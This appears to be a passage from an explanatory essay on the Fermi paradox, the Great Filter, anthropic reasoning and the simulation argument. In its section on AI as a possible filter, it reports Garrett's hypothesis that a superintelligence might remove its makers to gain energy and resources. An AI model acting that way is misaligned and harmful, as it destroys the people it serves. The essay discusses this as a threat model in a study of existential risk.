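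The assumption with the largest effect is about what we can infer from our own existence. The 73% figure rests on the assumption that our existence is no evidence of how common civilizations are. The figure falls to 54% if we instead reason as though each of us were a person picked at random from all civilizations, and to below 1% if we treat our existence as evidence that civilizations like ours are common. Further astronomical data cannot settle which approach is right, because the disagreement is about how to reason from the data.

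For someone sure that life starts easily, the leading explanation in *Where is everybody?* is that other civilizations never left home. Hanson's reasoning leads to the same conclusion, but the obstacle need not be extinction, since travel between the stars might be impractical. Claude gave a 15% prior probability to a barrier that stops every civilization from spreading. The observations cannot distinguish such a barrier from expansion that is possible but extremely rare.

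### Messerly's uncertainty about the future

Neither the 2015 essay nor Messerly's *How To Live With Doubt About Life's Meaning* (2016) mentions aliens or the Great Filter, so neither shows which explanation of the Fermi paradox he prefers, if any. The 2016 essay is about how to live without knowing whether life is meaningful or the future will be good. Messerly wrote it in reply to a reader who struggled to reconcile a natural zest for life with the thought that life is pointless.

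Messerly tells her that reflection never fully removes this worry, which extends beyond our own deaths to those of "our children, and their children, and all children, and everything else". Activity and the company of people we love can relieve it for a while. He also recommends working towards a future without limits, although "we don't know that reality will progress". He calls this a way to live but does not claim it solves the problem.

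Messerly asks people only to try to overcome human limits, so his advice does not depend on where the filter lies, although their chance of success does. If the filter is early, the silence gives no reason to think they will fail. If it is late, whatever stopped other civilizations from expanding might also stop them.

But a civilization could achieve a fully meaningful life for its members without expanding to other stars. It could defeat ageing, enlarge its members' minds and remain around one star for billions of years without our noticing. If travel between the stars is impractical, the galaxy could contain many such civilizations and we would still see no sign of them.

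## What the two arguments imply for human survival and for AI

Messerly addressed the dangers of technology in a reply to the computer scientist Bill Joy. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in *Wired* in 2000, Joy warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. He traced his alarm to meeting the inventor Ray Kurzweil in 1998 and wanted people to give up the most dangerous lines of research. In his reply, *I'm glad the future doesn't need us*, Messerly (2003) called Joy's outlook "pessimistic futurism".

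A future without humans could mean that they died out and left nothing behind, or that something better replaced them. Messerly hopes that our descendants will overcome human limits, so he can welcome humans being replaced and still dread extinction. But he also thinks that meaning comes from consciousness, so intelligent successors that felt nothing would not preserve what he values.

Messerly hopes that humanity will survive but does not predict it. The simulation argument and the Fermi paradox both bear on how likely that is, though people who accept the reasoning still disagree about how worried to be.

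### How the extinction claim relates to a late filter

Bostrom's extinction claim and a late Great Filter would both mean that civilizations like ours rarely get much further. Bostrom's claim is about the share of civilizations at our level that fail, so it could be true even if very few such civilizations ever existed. A late filter would prevent most civilizations at our stage from expanding visibly through space, and the empty sky is evidence for one only if many civilizations have reached that stage.

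A civilization could also become posthuman without expanding, for example by building a planet-sized computer. If 10 million civilizations had reached our stage and 1% had become posthuman, all 100,000 would have had to remain undetected. Anyone who believes in a late filter this large must therefore think that either it stops nearly every civilization before the posthuman stage or posthuman civilizations almost never spread.

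Only a filter that acts before the posthuman stage counts against the simulation hypothesis, and even a very strict one might not be enough. The planet-sized computer that Bradbury described could repeat all the thinking in human history about 3 trillion times in a year. If only one civilization in 10 million became posthuman, and 1% of those ran ancestor-simulations on such a computer for a year, simulated people would still outnumber unsimulated ones by about 3,000 to 1.

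### Why neither gives a cause or a date

Bostrom points out that his first claim does not imply that we will die out soon. Humanity might remain near its present level of technology for a very long time before going extinct. Technological civilization might collapse and leave simpler societies on Earth indefinitely, or collapse and recover repeatedly. Permanent stagnation would still be an existential catastrophe.

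A late filter need not be deadly either. In *How the 'Great Filter' could explain why we haven't found intelligent aliens*, the astrophysicist Paul Sutter suggests that settling the galaxy may be harder than we think, or boring for reasons we have not discovered. Future technology might also turn our attention inward.

People who do expect a disaster disagree about which one. Bostrom's example is self-replicating nanobots that feed on organic matter, which someone might design to destroy all life on Earth. In *Avoiding the “Great Filter”* (2022), Jiang, Rosen and colleagues propose five candidates: nuclear war, pandemics, AI, asteroid or comet impacts, and climate change. The silence is equally compatible with several of these, so we cannot tell from it which is most dangerous.

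A filter has to stop nearly every civilization, which counts against some candidates, such as asteroid impacts. The impact that killed about 75% of Earth's species happened 66 million years ago. If impacts of that size happen about once in 66 million years, and a civilization needs 10,000 years to settle other stars, the chance of one striking during that period is about 1 in 6,600. Impacts are a danger to us, but they could not have stopped millions of civilizations at our stage.

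Centauri Dreams (2013), in an account of Hanson's views, adds that we cannot predict what a filter ahead of us would be. One reason to think so is that a danger that was easy to foresee and prevent would stop only careless civilizations. A late filter would therefore have to be hard to foresee, or hard to avoid even if foreseen.

The timing is just as uncertain. A late filter must act before a civilization has spread too widely for one disaster to end it. If settling other stars becomes practical within 200 years, the filter has to act within roughly that time, but if it takes 100,000 years, the disaster could be that far away.

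### Whether our existence points to a late filter

Katja Grace, who studies long-term risks, argued in her 2010 thesis *Anthropic Reasoning in the Great Filter* that our existence may be evidence of danger ahead. One version of her argument uses the self-indication assumption, under which you should favour a hypothesis in proportion to how many observers in your situation it implies. Many civilizations reach our stage if the filter is late, but few do if it is early, so a late filter is more probable under this assumption.

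The effect can be very large. Suppose that with an early filter only one civilization in the galaxy reaches our stage, and that with a late filter 1,000 do. The rule then makes the late filter 1,000 times more likely relative to the early one:

| Probability of a late filter before applying the rule | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 99.1% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 50% |

Even someone who began almost sure the filter was early would end up thinking a late one at least as likely. Claude's estimate of the probability that we are alone in the Milky Way fell sharply under the same assumption.

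People who reject the rule say that our existence gives us no such information. Centauri Dreams' *The ‘Great Filter’ Tackles Fermi* (2008) quotes Bostrom's point that all observers find themselves on a "success story" planet, however rare life is. We would see intelligent life on our own planet whether it had arisen on one planet or a thousand, so seeing it does not help us choose between an early and a late filter.

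Bostrom also has a thought experiment against the self-indication assumption. Physicists have narrowed the possibilities to two theories that fit the evidence equally well, but one implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. They are about to run an experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely. Most people find this conclusion absurd, but it follows from the assumption.

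Supporters of the rule can answer that rejecting it also has strange results. Without it, some ways of reasoning lead to the doomsday argument, which holds that humanity will probably end fairly soon, because otherwise we would be among the unusually early humans. The self-indication assumption cancels that argument, but Grace argues that it then leads to another gloomy forecast for a different reason.

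Nobody has found a rule that avoids every strange result, so the figures in the table are not a measured risk. Rejecting Grace's argument would not show that we are safe, either. Bostrom notes that a filter in our past would not remove the dangers in our future. If one civilization in a billion reached our stage and half of those then destroyed themselves, nearly all of the filter would be early and we would still have a 50% chance of disaster.

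### Whether AI could be the filter

Michael Garrett, the director of the Jodrell Bank Centre for Astrophysics, argued in 2024 that AI could be the Great Filter. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) quotes his paper at length. Garrett expects AI to lead to artificial superintelligence, AI that surpasses human intelligence and can redesign itself. He assumes that other technological civilizations would develop it too.

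AI is advancing much faster than space travel, so on Garrett's account a civilization faces the dangers of AI while it is still confined to one planet. Its members might use AI as a weapon and end up in a nuclear war. A superintelligence might also decide that its makers use too much energy and too many resources. Garrett concludes that civilizations can communicate across space for only about 100 to 200 years before they collapse.

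Such short lifetimes would explain why radio searches have found nothing. If a new civilization appeared somewhere in the galaxy every 50 years and lasted for 150, only three would exist at a time, and a telescope pointed at a small patch of sky would almost certainly miss them. Garrett therefore stresses the value of wide-field telescopes.

It is harder to explain why nobody has settled the galaxy. At the same rate, 20 million civilizations would have appeared in the last billion years, and AI would have had to stop practically all of them, whatever their biology or politics. Garrett thinks this is plausible because technology changes so fast that all of them will probably misjudge its effects. Centauri Dreams questions the word "probable" because that judgment relies so heavily on our own outlook.

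An AI that destroyed its makers might also survive them. Garrett says that machines would be especially well suited to space because they could tolerate long journeys and harsh conditions. He takes the lack of visible machine civilizations as further support for a filter that acts within a few centuries, but then something must stop the machines as well. A nuclear war could do so by destroying the power stations and factories they needed. A superintelligence that removed its makers to get more resources fits less well, because the same motive would give it a reason to collect resources from other stars.

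*The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that if superintelligence were easy to build and many civilizations had reached our stage, some of their machines should have spread by now. One commenter objected that nothing self-replicating could survive a trip between stars. Another cited a calculation that six hours of the Sun's energy would be enough to launch 40 probes to every galaxy we could ever reach. If that is roughly right, energy is not the obstacle, but a probe would still have to survive the journey and build something when it arrived. On this reasoning, the faster AI advances on Earth, the more likely an early filter becomes, because it is harder to believe that AI is the hard part.

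If the filter is early, few or no civilizations have ever built a superintelligence, and the sky would look empty whether such machines usually helped their makers or usually killed them. The empty sky is therefore poor evidence that AI is either safe or dangerous, and people have to judge the risk by studying AI itself.

Garrett also recommends regulating AI and settling other planets. Settlers could test advanced AI in isolated places, and a disaster on one planet would not end the species. One reader of Centauri Dreams replied that distance would not protect anyone from a hostile superintelligence, because machines can withstand greater acceleration than humans can and could reach a colony before the settlers did. Colonies would give better protection against a nuclear war on Earth.

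*The Rise of Space AI Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (Tomaswick, 2026) describes a proposal by Sergey Ivliev, who has a doctorate in mathematical economics. He explains the silence as a result of advanced AI, without assuming a disaster. Ivliev considers civilizations whose AI can design, build, repair and launch spacecraft using industry away from their home planet. He argues that such a civilization would have no use for conquest or prestige, but would still want to insure itself against the loss of its home and could do so by sending out small probes.

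Each probe would weigh about 10 kilograms and carry the civilization's knowledge, perhaps with some biological material, so that an AI could rebuild everything after a catastrophe. Accelerating it to 1% of the speed of light takes about 4.5 × 10^13 joules, which a one-gigawatt power station produces in less than 13 hours. The probes would use few local resources, and the AI would limit their ability to copy themselves so that they could not overrun the galaxy. We would have little chance of detecting them, so the galaxy could contain many successful civilizations and still look empty.

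Hanson's point about competition is also a problem for Ivliev. Quiet expansion explains the silence only if practically every advanced civilization chooses it and none of their members or machines ever breaks the rule against unlimited copying.

Tomaswick also concludes that if these probes are so cheap and we find none in our solar system, we may be among the first civilizations to get this far, or few may survive the move from a planet into space. But small, inactive probes would be hard to find even nearby, so failing to find them is weak evidence for now.

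### Whether a simulation would explain the silence

Wait But Why's *The Fermi Paradox* (2014) includes a simulation among its possible answers to Fermi's question. If we live in one, its makers may not have programmed any other life. They might have left out aliens to save computing power, just as they might leave out the details of distant stars. In that case, we couldn't infer from the empty sky how often real civilizations survive.

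The simulators might instead have copied the sky their own ancestors saw. The silence would then be a fact about the outside universe too, but a less alarming one, because the people who first saw that empty sky had descendants who became posthuman.

The silence is not strong evidence that we live in a simulation, however. Suppose you give the simulation hypothesis a 20% probability, and you think an empty sky is certain in a simulation but has only a 50% chance otherwise. Seeing an empty sky should then raise that probability to 33%. If Sandberg, Drexler and Ord are right that an empty sky is unsurprising even outside a simulation, the increase should be smaller.

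Simulations make a much bigger difference to Grace's argument. In her comparison, a late filter gives 1,000 civilizations like ours and an early filter gives one. But if that one civilization becomes posthuman and runs a million ancestor-simulations, the early filter gives about a million civilizations that seem to their members just like ours. The self-indication assumption then favours the early filter by about 1,000 to 1. People who accept this assumption and think such simulations are likely should therefore worry less about a late filter and expect to be living in a simulation.

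That would not make them safe. *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* (Saad, 2023) examines how large-scale simulations of societies interact with catastrophic risks, partly to inform people who may have to decide whether to build such simulations. People inside a simulation would depend on someone else's decisions of this kind. Someone who gives the simulation hypothesis a 30% probability also gives a 70% probability to living in the original world, where a late filter, if there is one, would be as dangerous as before.
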